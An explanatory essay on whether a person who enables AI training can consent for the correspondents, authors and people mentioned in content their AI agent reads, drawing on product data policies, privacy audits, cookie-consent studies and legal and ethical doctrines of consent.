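# Can users consent on behalf of third parties whose content their AI agent reads?

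## What happens when an AI agent reads something for its user?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it open web pages, read messages and files, and act on them for a user. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a prompt and stops, an agent takes a step, gets the result and picks the next step, often while the user is busy with something else. Much of what it reads is other people's articles and emails, or facts about their lives. If the user has agreed to let the developer (the company that runs the agent) train its models on the agent's data, that material may enter training even though nobody asked the people who wrote it or the people it describes.

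In October 2026, the Associated Press reported on two new products, Meta's personal assistant Muse and OpenAI's dots, a line of "always on" helpers. The report, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), quoted Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy. An agent that goes through your inbox, Rivera said, is "also reading what your friends and family sent you", and those people may have had no say in it.

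The same report covers a different complaint. The columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his granting the access it needed. Meta replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in". A clearer permission screen might prevent another dispute over whether a user gave permission, but it wouldn't resolve Rivera's point, because even if the user understood everything and agreed, the friends and family would not have consented.

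A simple case helps to keep the pieces apart. Ana has agreed to training. She asks her agent to help her understand her brother's illness, and it reads three things:

1. a newspaper article behind a paywall that she pays for;
2. an email from her brother about his diagnosis;
3. an open web page whose owner refuses GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data. (Owners do this in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch.)

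### From the page to the training set

The model can only produce output such as text, so to open the newspaper article it writes a request. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the model's context, which is the text and images the model works from when it produces its next output. The cycle then repeats.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer in the cloud. The agent pauses at the newspaper's login page, Ana types her password into a form hidden from the model, and the agent continues in her signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks. So the newspaper's server sends the article to the developer's remote computer rather than to Ana's laptop. Muse and dots also run on dedicated cloud computers.

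What the agent then takes from the page depends on how its makers built it. According to *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), it may work from a screenshot, the page's underlying code (the Document Object Model, or DOM), the accessibility tree (the simplified outline that screen readers use), or a mixture of these. A screenshot misses anything inside a closed menu, but the code often includes it, so an agent that reads the code can take in material that Ana would never have seen on her screen.

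Next, the content goes to wherever the model runs, usually the developer's servers. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the network traffic of the ten most popular AI browser assistants. Nine of them produced their answers on a server. What they sent there ranged from part of a page to its full code. One assistant, Merlin, also sent the contents of web forms, which on the test pages included medical records from a university health portal. These were browser extensions from early 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about agents on sale now. But the reason for the traffic remains, since an agent is useless until the model has received the content. A browser's vendor, by contrast, is normally not a party to what someone does on a page, as *PromptPET* (2026) observes.

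The agent's provider may also store what the agent reads. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, which covers its coding agent, explains that OpenAI stores whatever enters the agent's context, such as page text, screenshots, the agent's requests to its tools, and summaries, but keeps no separate complete record of what happens in the browser. In Ana's case, OpenAI could store the article itself, along with screenshots and a summary of it. If she later clears the conversation, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the conversation and unlinked it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. While OpenAI keeps the conversation, a limited number of staff and contractors may look at it to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless she has opted out, improve the models.

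According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its datasets before training on them. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this kind of filtering removes. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 policy documents from six large American developers and found that only Microsoft named specific identifiers it strips from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. They doubted that even this would be enough, because the rest of a conversation can identify a person. An email that mentions a rare diagnosis, a small town and a sister called Ana may identify her brother without naming him. Filtering out personal information also would not address the newspaper's complaint, which would be about copying.

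Content that is kept may become training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it does better on the examples, which spreads their influence through a model that all the developer's customers use. Vekaria and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes fitted sensitive passages so closely that they could later expose them. Deleting the conversation after training does not undo the training, and neither does opting out, since OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and this is more literally true once a model has been trained on it.

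Whether a particular article or email ever gets this far, neither Ana nor its author can normally tell.

### Two uses of the same text

The agent processed the article to do what Ana asked, which is use for the task. The developer may then have kept the article and used it to improve its models. That is a different use, use for training, and it serves the developer's own purposes.

The first use is fairly easy to justify. Ana's brother sent her the email so that she would read it, and she may need help reading it. The newspaper sold her access so that she could learn what the article says. *PromptPET*'s point about necessity also applies, because the agent has to receive a text to summarise it.

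None of this applies to training. Ana has her answer before any training begins, so training cannot be a condition of getting it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts by default, and it offered those accounts ChatGPT agent, a browsing product it has since withdrawn. The agent could therefore do its work without the training. Training adds a new purpose, and an old principle of data protection opposes adding one without notice. King and colleagues call it purpose limitation, meaning that a company should use data only for the purpose for which it collected them.

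OpenAI argues that training on content people share makes its models better at solving those people's specific problems and improves the models' general capability and safety. That may well be true, and it gives Ana a reason to agree to training. It is a weaker reason to think she can agree for her brother, who may not use the product and whose email was about something else.

The two uses are also harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported from Muse's internal instructions that each agent keeps pages, updated every hour, on the people in its user's chats, messages and emails, including people who do not use Muse. The pages cover how the user met them, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Meta defends this as memory that makes the assistant helpful, which barely places it on the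 task side. But the agents are also instructed to remove identifying details from what they learn and pass the lessons on, and Meta told TIME that it uses these de-identified "learnings" to improve the product overall. That use serves Meta's own purpose, whether or not the learnings count as a training set.

Using third parties' messages only for the user's task is not necessarily harmless either. In *Who are you?* (2026), researchers built a program to impersonate the lead author in chats with his friends. For each reply, it retrieved the 50 most relevant excerpts from ten years of his conversations and placed them in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nobody trained the model on the conversations, and the terms of the paid service barred Google from using the prompts to improve its products. In 7 of 10 rounds, the friends picked the program as the real person over another friend who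 was pretending to be him, though ten rounds are too few to rule out luck. The researchers replaced the senders' names and deleted the messages when the study ended. Someone who connects an inbox at home is unlikely to take these precautions.

Rivera's objection was not new, and it also applies before any training takes place. Two months before the Associated Press report, Sataua (2026) described in the Fortune article *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* how a Mac user can give ChatGPT access to years of Apple Messages without permission from anyone else in the threads. Searching the messages to answer that user counts as using them for the task, but what may happen to a message once it is part of a ChatGPT conversation is a separate question.

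The answer depends on this difference because someone can think Ana is free to show her brother's email to an assistant and still doubt that she can donate it to a company.

### Whose permission is missing

The third parties, meaning everyone other than the user and the developer whose work or personal information the agent reads, are a mixed group.

Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying. Ana's contract with the newspaper lets her read the article, but only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can license copying it for training.

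Correspondents such as Ana's brother have an interest in privacy. His is strong here, since California's consumer privacy act counts both the contents of emails and information about a person's health as sensitive. He will usually also hold copyright in the email's wording, because he wrote it.

People mentioned in a message are in the weakest position, because they did not send it and may not know it exists. The brother's email, for example, may name his doctor or say that his daughter has had a genetic test.

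Site owners control a server and may turn visitors away from it, even if they own none of the content, as with a forum. Their traditional tool, robots.txt, dates from 1994 and was meant for search engines' crawlers. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, describe it as an honour system and report that owners and their suppliers have moved to firmer measures. For example, Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, has blocked AI crawlers since July 2025 unless the site owner lets them in. They think such blocking goes too far when an agent acts on a person's behalf, and argue that the agent should inherit that person's rights of access. Even on their view, the agent inherits Ana's right to read the page, but it could inherit a right to have a company train on the page only if Ana had that right herself.

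The owner of the page in Ana's third item refused a crawler by name. That refusal need not stop Ana's agent, which is a different visitor and comes because she sent it. The page may then be used in training after her agent reads it, even though the owner had kept the crawler from collecting it for that purpose.

These rights differ in kind and belong to different people, so permission for one does not necessarily cover the others. If the newspaper licensed its whole archive for training, the patients named in its articles would still not have agreed to anything. Ana's brother could consent for himself but not for his doctor.

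OpenAI has excluded some third-party content from training even when the user has agreed to it. According to its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, the company does not train its general models directly on Gmail messages that ChatGPT reads through the connected app, even if the user has training switched on. The exceptions are text that the user pastes in, conversations sent as feedback, and whatever ChatGPT includes in its response, so OpenAI could train on a summary of the diagnosis even though it would not train directly on the email. According to *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, OpenAI also excluded pages that blocked GPTBot from training when users viewed them in Atlas, a browser it has since retired, even if those users had opted in. The help page for its newer cloud browser has no such exception and refers only to the user's data controls.

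### Consent is one justification among several

Consent is a person's free and informed permission, which allows an act that would otherwise wrong them or breach their rights. Training on the three items can be lawful without consent. European data protection law accepts other grounds for processing personal data, including a contract and the developer's legitimate interests. American copyright law allows some copying without a licence as fair use, and EU law has an exception for text and data mining. King and colleagues point out that California's privacy act does not prohibit the collection of personal data and does not cover most publicly available information.

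So even if Ana's agreement doesn't cover her brother, the developer could still be acting lawfully, on a ground that has nothing to do with her. If such a ground covers his email, her agreement may add little where he is concerned. Otherwise, much depends on whether she had any standing to agree on his behalf.

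## What do the training settings ask, and how does their design change what is collected?

Someone in Ana's position can agree to training without doing anything, because the large developers turn it on by default. The developer also decides how much of what her agent reads the agreement covers, and OpenAI has set two different limits within a year.

### Atlas and its successors

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Atlas* describes two training switches. "Improve the model for everyone" covered chats, and "Include web browsing" covered the pages a user visited. The second switch was off by default and available only while the first was on.

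The first switch, the chat setting, also covered pages that a user attached to a chat. Under these rules, if Ana had only read the newspaper article in Atlas, OpenAI would not have trained on it unless she had turned on the browsing switch. If she had then asked ChatGPT in the sidebar to explain a paragraph, the article would have become part of a chat. OpenAI could have trained on it under the chat setting, although neither her subscription nor the newspaper's rights would have changed.

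Information from a page could also enter training indirectly while the browsing switch was off. If users turned on "browser memories", OpenAI's servers summarised the pages they visited, filtered out details such as identity numbers and medical records, and kept short facts for later. If one of those facts informed a chat, the chat setting determined whether it could be used for training.

OpenAI promised not to train on pages that refused GPTBot, and users could not remove this limit. The promise, in OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* FAQ, covers content that OpenAI acquired through users' interactions in Atlas, which is broad enough to include pages attached to a chat. Leaving aside how well such refusals work, the promise gave some third parties a veto over the user's consent. Only site owners had this veto, because they refuse GPTBot through robots.txt, and Ana's brother has no equivalent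 for his emails.

Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, and it also offers the cloud browser that Ana used to open the newspaper. For the Codex version of the Chrome extension, OpenAI applies its ordinary ChatGPT and Codex data controls to whatever enters the agent's context. OpenAI's current list of those controls, *Data controls in ChatGPT*, has no separate switch for browsing.

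The main switch on that list is an opt-out, so training is on for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans until the user turns it off.

The Chrome extension may collect less than Atlas did from someone who is only browsing, because OpenAI stores a page only once the agent has taken it into its context. Atlas separated the pages a user only visited from the pages she brought to the model, and applied a cautious default to the first group. But when an agent browses, it takes the pages it reads into its context, so they all fall into the second group, including pages that the user never chose and may never see.

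It is also unclear whether the GPTBot exclusion still applies. OpenAI named only Atlas in its promise to publishers, and it does not repeat the promise in its list of data controls, its guide to the Chrome extension, or *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI may still filter out pages that block GPTBot before training. But an owner who blocks GPTBot today, like the owner of Ana's third page, will find nothing in these documents that extends the exclusion to content collected by users' agents.

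The opt-out does not cover everything. The coding agent Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the places where Codex works. Turning off the main switch does not change this setting, and OpenAI's list gives a default for the main switch but not for this one. If Ana has opted out but clicks thumbs-up on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including any content her agent brought into it. During sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, OpenAI may use content from personal accounts even when the user has opted out.

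A temporary chat is safer because OpenAI does not use it to improve its models, though it may keep the chat for up to 30 days. Ana would have to think of using one for her brother's sake before starting the conversation, without any on-screen mention of him.

### What developers ask, and whom

OpenAI invites users, in the text beside its switch, to let it train on "your content" and says this makes ChatGPT better for everyone. King and colleagues quote this text and see it as an appeal to guilt, since refusing looks like withholding a public good. The phrase "your content" matters more for third parties, because Ana can't tell from it that her answer also covers her brother's email.

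People who use agents also see many prompts that are not about training. For example, OpenAI's desktop browser and Chrome extension normally prompt users before using a new website. These prompts are about access, so a user may answer dozens of them without considering training.

Meta launched Muse in the European Union on 7 December with separate controls for reading and training. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), users choose what Muse may read in a connected account, and a different setting determines whether Meta can use their conversations to help improve its models. Approving an action, such as sending an email, is a third decision. This is better than a single "agree" button because Ana could let Muse read her mail while refusing training, but she still makes all three decisions without her brother having any say.

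Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that in the United States, where Muse appeared first, Meta can use queries to its models by default, but users can turn this off. It is unclear whether "queries" include emails that Muse fetches. It is also unclear whether opting out stops Muse agents from passing on de-identified lessons, which TIME found they do.

More prompts would not necessarily help. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Some experimental evidence supports the worry that people answer such questions badly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which participants used a website to train an imagined personal assistant to share data about matters such as health and finance. They often gave it too much permission or too little, even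 though the study asked them directly, whereas a training switch is usually in a menu.

Meta also has a rule for private messages. Mike Clark wrote in *Privacy Matters*, in wording changed in November 2025, that Meta does not train its AIs on messages with friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat" chooses to share them with those AIs. In a group of eight, any one member can therefore share messages that the other seven wrote, without telling them. The wording is also older than Muse. A person who forwards one message to a chatbot has plainly chosen to share it, but it is harder to say whether someone who connects a whole account to an agent has chosen to share everything in it.

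Google's Gemini, available as an app and inside the Chrome browser, can also draw on data including message and call logs if the user gives permission, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A Google spokesperson said the company does not train on this information when the registered user is under 13. The exemption depends on the account holder's age, so it doesn't cover a ten-year-old whose texts are on a parent's phone.

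Microsoft comes closest to a general rule that protects third parties. When King and colleagues read its policies for the Copilot chatbot in 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, removed names and addresses from chats, and said it tried to blur faces in images. Ana's brother's email would have stayed out of training if she had uploaded it as a file, but if she had pasted it into the chat, his protection would have been the removal of names and addresses.

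The terms for consumer accounts compare as follows. Those for Claude, Gemini and Copilot date mostly from 2025.

| Product | What may enter training | Default | Who is asked | Exclusions that help third parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats, including what the agent reads into them | On | The user | Gmail read through the connected app, with exceptions; none stated for pages that refuse GPTBot | OpenAI |
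| Muse | Queries to Meta's models | On | The user | Private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them | Axios; Clark |
| Claude | Chats | On since September 2025 | The user | None reported | King and colleagues |
| Gemini | Chats, uploaded files and images | On | The user | None reported | King and colleagues |
| Copilot | Chats, voice and images | On | The user | Uploaded files; Microsoft also tries to remove names and blur faces | King and colleagues |

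### What policies and products look like across the industry

As the Claude row shows, until September 2025 Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had opted in. It then made training the default, and since then all six developers that King and colleagues studied have trained on consumer chats unless the user objects. The six are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find documents that appeared only inside the products. They coded the provisions by hand, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

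The finding is less certain for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. The team is also inconsistent about Google. They write that the company offered no clear way to opt out, but their comparison table lists one. Finally, a policy is evidence of what a company has reserved the right to do, which may be more than it does.

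OpenAI's exemption for business accounts is typical of these developers. King and colleagues object that this gives paying organisations privacy that ordinary consumers have to seek out. The exemption also means that whether OpenAI may train on the brother's email can depend on which account Ana's agent uses to read it, her personal one or her employer's. He has no way of knowing which it will be when he writes.

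*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that covers agents as well as chatbots. Of the 22 large technology and AI companies they considered, 18 had suitable public products, 30 in total. In October 2026 they used Claude Opus 5.5 to gather policies, help pages and developer documents, and checked every page themselves. They found 788 documented ways to stop or limit a practice.

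Of the 29 products to which a training opt-out could apply, 18 had one. Only 6 of 30 let users refuse review by staff. A larger share, 21 of 28, let users limit which apps, sites, files or networks the agent can reach. This control may be more useful to the brother, since an agent that can't open Ana's inbox can't pass his email on to anyone, though it also can't help Ana with her inbox.

The documents stated the default for only 40% of the settings and actions, and for 19% of the opt-outs that a user must request from the company. A user who reads the help page carefully may therefore still not know what she has agreed to.

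The audit has limits, some of which Kochar and colleagues point out. They recorded what companies document but did not test whether the controls work, and they conducted the audit from within the United States. They counted 20 controls for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, but reported training opt-outs only as a total, so it is unclear whether Comet is among the 18. They also searched for controls that a user, an administrator or a software developer can operate, not for ones that would let a correspondent refuse.

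They propose that developers should not train on an agent's data unless the user has expressly allowed it. They built a demonstration in which a patient asks an assistant about a blood pressure reading. With no preferences set, the conversation also went into an analytics log, a training dataset and an advertising platform. The patient got the same answer after turning all three off, though the demonstration was small.

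A training setting applies only to material the developer has already received, which depends on the product's design. Vekaria and colleagues measured what the developers received from the ten browser assistants in their study. They tested each assistant on 20 websites, ten public and ten private, using a proxy to read what the browser sent. On each site they asked for a summary of the page, then asked a follow-up question. Four assistants (Merlin, MaxAI, Monica and ChatGPT for Google) extracted page contents on all 20 sites, and the researchers saw whole email threads, including addresses, leave the browser. A fifth, Harpa, collected users' personal messages from a messaging platform, although its Chrome store listing said it did not collect user data.

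Two assistants worked differently. Wiseone asked the user's permission for each new website. When asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to Perplexity's server, which then fetched the page. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it could not see her private pages. With that design, the brother's email would never have reached the developer, whatever the training setting, but Ana could not have had it summarised either. Agents that work in signed-in accounts are more useful because they can read private pages, but they lack this protection. Amazon is now suing over Comet's use of customers' logins.

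### How defaults and buttons change the answer

King and colleagues argue that defaults matter because most people never change them, especially when the effects are not visible. They base this on general research on choice and did not test it on chatbot users. The most closely related controlled experiments are on the cookie banners that ask visitors to European websites to accept tracking.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent banner on a German website and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. Visitors accepted more tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Nudges, such as highlighting the "accept" button or pre-ticking boxes, had a large effect. The researchers concluded that if websites asked for each purpose separately and left everything off by default, fewer than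 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the result for the missing button agrees with the German experiment's finding on nudges.

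These effects probably run in the same direction for training settings. On the ChatGPT website, a signed-in user accepts training by doing nothing. To refuse, she has to open the account menu, select Settings and then Data controls, find the switch, turn it off and confirm. This resembles the banner with no "reject" button, although here the user sees no banner. Before it ended, Atlas had one switch for chats and another for browsing. Given the result about separate choices, a single switch for everything the agent reads should lead more people to hand over web content, even if nobody's opinion of training has changed.

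The percentages from the cookie experiments don't carry over to training settings. Cookie banners interrupt people on site after site, and many people click whatever makes the banner go away. A training switch covers an account for years, and the account's owner may never see it, so the default could matter even more than it does for cookies. But some people may agree to training because they want to help improve a product they like, a reason that rarely applies to tracking cookies. The cookie experiments also measured choices about the visitor's own data, so we can't infer from them how Ana would answer if she were reminded on the screen that her brother's emails were included.

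The rate of agreement under either an opt-in or an opt-out partly measures how many people never changed the setting. A low rate under an opt-in would therefore not show that users object to training, just as a high rate under an opt-out does not show that they approve of it. But an opt-in gives the developer evidence that the users who agreed took some action. With an opt-out, the developer can't distinguish a user who thought about the question and left training on from one who never opened the menu.

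### When one correspondent is enough

Defaults also affect people who don't use agents at all. Suppose Ana's brother has written to k people over the years, and each of them has independently opted in to training with probability p. The chance that a given correspondent has not opted in is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them has is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one has opted in is therefore

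1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 50 correspondents and an opt-in rate of 5%, the chance that at least one has opted in is about 92%. The chance passes 50% at 14 correspondents. For it to be below 10% with 50 correspondents, no more than about one person in 475 could opt in. The formula also fits Meta's rule about private messages if k is the number of people in the chat who could share them. In a group of eight where each member has a 5% chance of sharing the messages, the chance that someone does is 34%.

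The 92% is the chance of any exposure, whatever the amount. At 5%, the brother should expect two or three of his 50 correspondents to have opted in. If training were on by default and 80% of people left it on (an invented figure), he should expect 40 to allow it. Switching from that opt-out to the opt-in would cut the number who allow training by a factor of 16, but the chance that at least one does would fall only from nearly 100% to 92%. So a cautious default can greatly reduce how much third-party material a developer collects, but it gives any one person little assurance that none of theirs is included.

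The calculation assumes that everyone who opts in exposes what the brother wrote to them. In practice, this happens only if the correspondent uses an agent, connects it to the right mailbox and has it read the message, and the developer then keeps the text and selects it for training. If only one in five of those who opted in connected a mailbox, p would fall to 1% and the result to 39%. Rules like OpenAI's exclusion of Gmail would lower the result further, as would the exclusion of business accounts. If 20 of the 50 correspondents read their mail only through excluded business accounts, the original figure would drop to 79%.

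The correspondents' choices are also probably not independent, because families and colleagues tend to use the same products and follow each other's advice. If the 50 correspondents fell into five groups of ten, and everyone in a group made the same choice, there would be only five independent decisions. At a 5% opt-in rate, the chance that at least one group had opted in would be 23%. The expected number of exposed correspondents would still be two or three, but the brother would probably avoid exposure altogether, and if he didn't, ten people's mail would be involved at once.

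Other things increase the risk. A correspondent may forward the brother's email to people he has never written to, which raises k without his knowledge. A thumbs-up can allow a conversation to be collected even if the account's owner opted out. Old emails are also at risk, because an agent can read them as easily as new ones. A friend who connects an inbox next year could expose an email the brother sent ten years ago, when neither of them could have known such a setting would exist.

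## When can one person consent for another?

A patient's permission makes a surgeon's cut an operation rather than an assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the usual structure of consent, in which a person agrees to what someone else will do to them, under a certain description. Ana's agreement to training fits this structure when the developer keeps her own questions, but it fits badly when the developer keeps her brother's email, because the privacy at stake is his and he has agreed to nothing.

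### The condition that better settings can't meet

Philosophers usually ask whether the person consenting understood the main facts and chose freely. For Ana, the main facts would include that the setting covers messages other people wrote. Some philosophers think her consent is valid only if she understood this, while others think a fair opportunity to find out is enough.

Consent is also limited to the act described. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, imagine a voice actor who lets a company use recordings to narrate audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also produce hate speech in the actor's voice, which the actor never agreed to.

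A developer could do a lot to meet these conditions for Ana by explaining the setting properly, leaving it off until she chooses to turn it on, and naming each use of the data. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that even this would be enough, because nobody can foresee everything a model will produce. Consent also requires standing, which is the authority to give the permission, and understanding the setting better doesn't give Ana that authority over her brother's privacy.

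The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's vocabulary for rights helps explain why. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, use it to divide the right to privacy into a claim and a power. The claim puts other people under a duty not to access someone's personal information. The power lets the holder waive that claim, as the owner of a diary does by inviting a friend to read it. When Ana's brother sent the email, he waived any claim against Ana's reading it, but he said nothing to the developer. In Munch and Mainz's example, a friend may post your news on social media if you have given permission, whereas you could post it without asking anyone.

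One common reason for requiring consent is that people usually judge what is good for them better than others do, and care about it more. Ana may know her brother well, but she doesn't bear the consequences if his diagnosis gets out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a rival view, a family-centred approach to medicine that gives decisions about a patient's care to the family. Its defenders trace it to Confucian thought. Several relatives who know the patient may well decide better than one frightened person. This is probably the most promising basis for Ana's standing, but it would give authority to the family as a whole, for the sake of the patient's care, so it wouldn't let one sister decide alone for a company's benefit. It would also give her no authority over the brother's doctor.

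### Guardians, proxies and delegates

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors follow an advance directive or turn to a proxy. Parents decide for young children on a similar basis. Ana's brother is a competent adult, so he still makes his own decisions. If his illness later left him unable to do so and Ana became his guardian, she could decide for him, but she would have to act for his good, and it is hard to see how giving his diagnosis to a developer would help him. If his daughter, whose genetic test the email mentions, is still a child, he can decide for her within similar limits, but Ana can't.

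Proxies often follow a standard called substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. But this standard only tells a proxy how to decide. Ana isn't her brother's proxy, and she can phone him to ask, even if his giving blood and joining medical studies suggest that he would be delighted to help improve an AI model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a future in which language models reliably predict which treatments patients would be glad to have had, and notes that the law and many people's moral sense still require a capable patient's consent. If even a very good prediction can't replace a patient's consent, Ana's guess is unlikely to replace her brother's.

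Presumed consent seems closer to what a developer would need, because it is meant for people who have said nothing. Doctors rely on it to treat unconscious patients, and some countries rely on it to take organs from people who didn't opt out before they died. In one sense, presumed consent means that the person really did agree, silently, which requires a convention that silence counts as a yes. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object has agreed in this way. There is no such convention for email, so someone who emails their sister hasn't silently agreed to let her AI agent read the message.

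It can also mean that the person would have agreed if anyone had been able to ask. That is a reasonable assumption about an unconscious patient, but much less reasonable about someone who can be reached by phone. Defenders of opt-out rules for organs also stress that opting out is easy, but the brother has no way to opt out. Some of them stop appealing to consent and argue that a transplant helps the recipient enormously and does the dead donor little harm. A developer could try a similar argument about training, but it would then be arguing that it doesn't need the brother's consent.

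That leaves delegation, which would work. If the brother wrote, "Do what you like with this, including letting them train on it," Ana would have his authority. Delegation requires him to say or do something, and it has a scope, like any other consent. If he wrote, "Show this to anyone who might help," Ana could show the email to a specialist and, quite plausibly, to an AI agent, but she could not agree to training on it, because training would not help with his illness.

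### Shared control of a house

Under American law, one person's consent to a police search can count against another person who never consented. In November 1970, police arrested a suspected bank robber named Matlock in the yard of the Wisconsin house where he lived. They didn't ask him whether they could search the house. Gayle Graff, who also lived there, let three officers in and agreed to a search. In a bedroom that she said she shared with Matlock, they found $4,995 in a diaper bag.

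In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that someone with "common authority" over a place can consent to a search of it, and that this consent is valid against an absent person who shares the authority. People have common authority when they share use of the place and generally have joint access or control for most purposes. Each of them can allow a search in their own right, and the others have "assumed the risk" that one of them will. Owning the building or holding a key isn't enough, so a landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's home, and a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's room.

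Ana's position looks stronger than Graff's because her brother has no access to her inbox and he sent her the email to keep. If the only question were who may look inside the inbox, she could let anyone in.

But the rule depends on what people who share a place expect of each other. The U.S. Supreme Court said so in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), and also recognised that authority can cover one part of a house and not another. An eight-year-old might be able to let a caller into the hall, but nobody would think the child could authorise a search of the parents' bedroom. By the same reasoning, a brother who emails his sister about an illness probably expects her to discuss it with her partner. It is much harder to argue that he accepted the risk of his email ending up in a training set, particularly if he wrote it before settings for AI training existed.

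*Randolph* also limited the rule. In July 2001 Janet Randolph told police in Georgia that her estranged husband, Scott, used cocaine and that there was evidence in the house. Scott was there and refused to let them search. Janet consented and led an officer to a bedroom, where he found a piece of drinking straw with powder on it. The Court ruled five to three that her consent couldn't justify the search against a resident who was present and objecting.

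The majority admitted that it was drawing a fine line. A resident who objects at the door overrides the other resident's consent, but that consent is valid if the resident who might have objected is asleep in the next room, as long as the police didn't remove anyone to avoid an objection. Chief Justice Roberts complained in dissent that the rule protected the luck of being at the door more than it protected privacy. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the Court refused to extend the rule to a resident who had objected earlier but was absent when the other resident consented.

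Ana's brother is always absent, so he would lose if courts applied these cases literally to the inbox. But the reason for the rule doesn't apply well to a developer. The Court didn't want to make officers search for possible objectors before acting on the permission they had. A developer designs its settings months in advance and could decide to exclude all correspondence. If the brother had written "please don't put this into any AI" at the top of the email, he would still be absent, but the text the developer collected would include his objection.

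The opinions in *Randolph* give Ana more support on a different point. Both sides accepted that a confidant may pass on information, and the brother's email is information. Roberts treated information, papers and places alike, writing that once someone shares them, they "remain private only at the discretion of the confidant". The majority called this a false equation, because letting the police into a home is different from reporting a secret, but it agreed that Janet could have told the police everything she knew.

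This helps Ana less than it appears to, because the Fourth Amendment limits what the government may do. These cases determine whether police can use evidence, not what friends or companies owe anyone. Roberts wrote that people may trust a friend to keep a confidence out of courtesy, custom or "honor among thieves", but that the Constitution doesn't protect such expectations. Morality or another law might still protect them.

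### A father's objection in Virginia

Medical researchers have faced a dispute much closer to Ana's. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) describes a young woman in a long-running twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University. In the summer of 1998, her father opened a questionnaire the university had sent for her and found that it included questions about her parents and her twin. He complained that the rest of the family was in effect taking part in research without having agreed to it.

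The federal Office for Protection from Research Risks accepted that the study had violated his privacy, according to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000). It also said that the university's review board, the committee that approves research on people, should have considered the risk to relatives. In January 2000 regulators halted all the university's research on human subjects, more than a thousand studies. Amber reported in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* that the official grounds were administrative and that the studies resumed by the end of the month, but according to the 2003 account, the last restrictions ended only in spring 2001.

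Researchers were alarmed. Family history had been a standard question for at least fifty years and had helped show that breast cancer runs in families. Some scientists stopped collecting it until the rules became clearer, according to VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). The American Society of Human Genetics warned that getting consent from every relative could make large family studies impossible. It also doubted that the information was strictly private, because the relatives had evidently told someone in the family.

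Advisers then tried to work out when a relative's consent mattered. Under the National Institutes of Health's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), which was advice and never became policy, what participants told researchers about relatives as background to their own lives would usually not count as private. But if researchers took identifiable private information from a relative's own documents, such as a medical record, the relative would become a research subject. In *Are third parties due protection*, Felice Levine, who helped to lead another advisory group's work on the problem, said that asking her how her father's early heart attack had affected her is very different from asking her to hand over his medical record.

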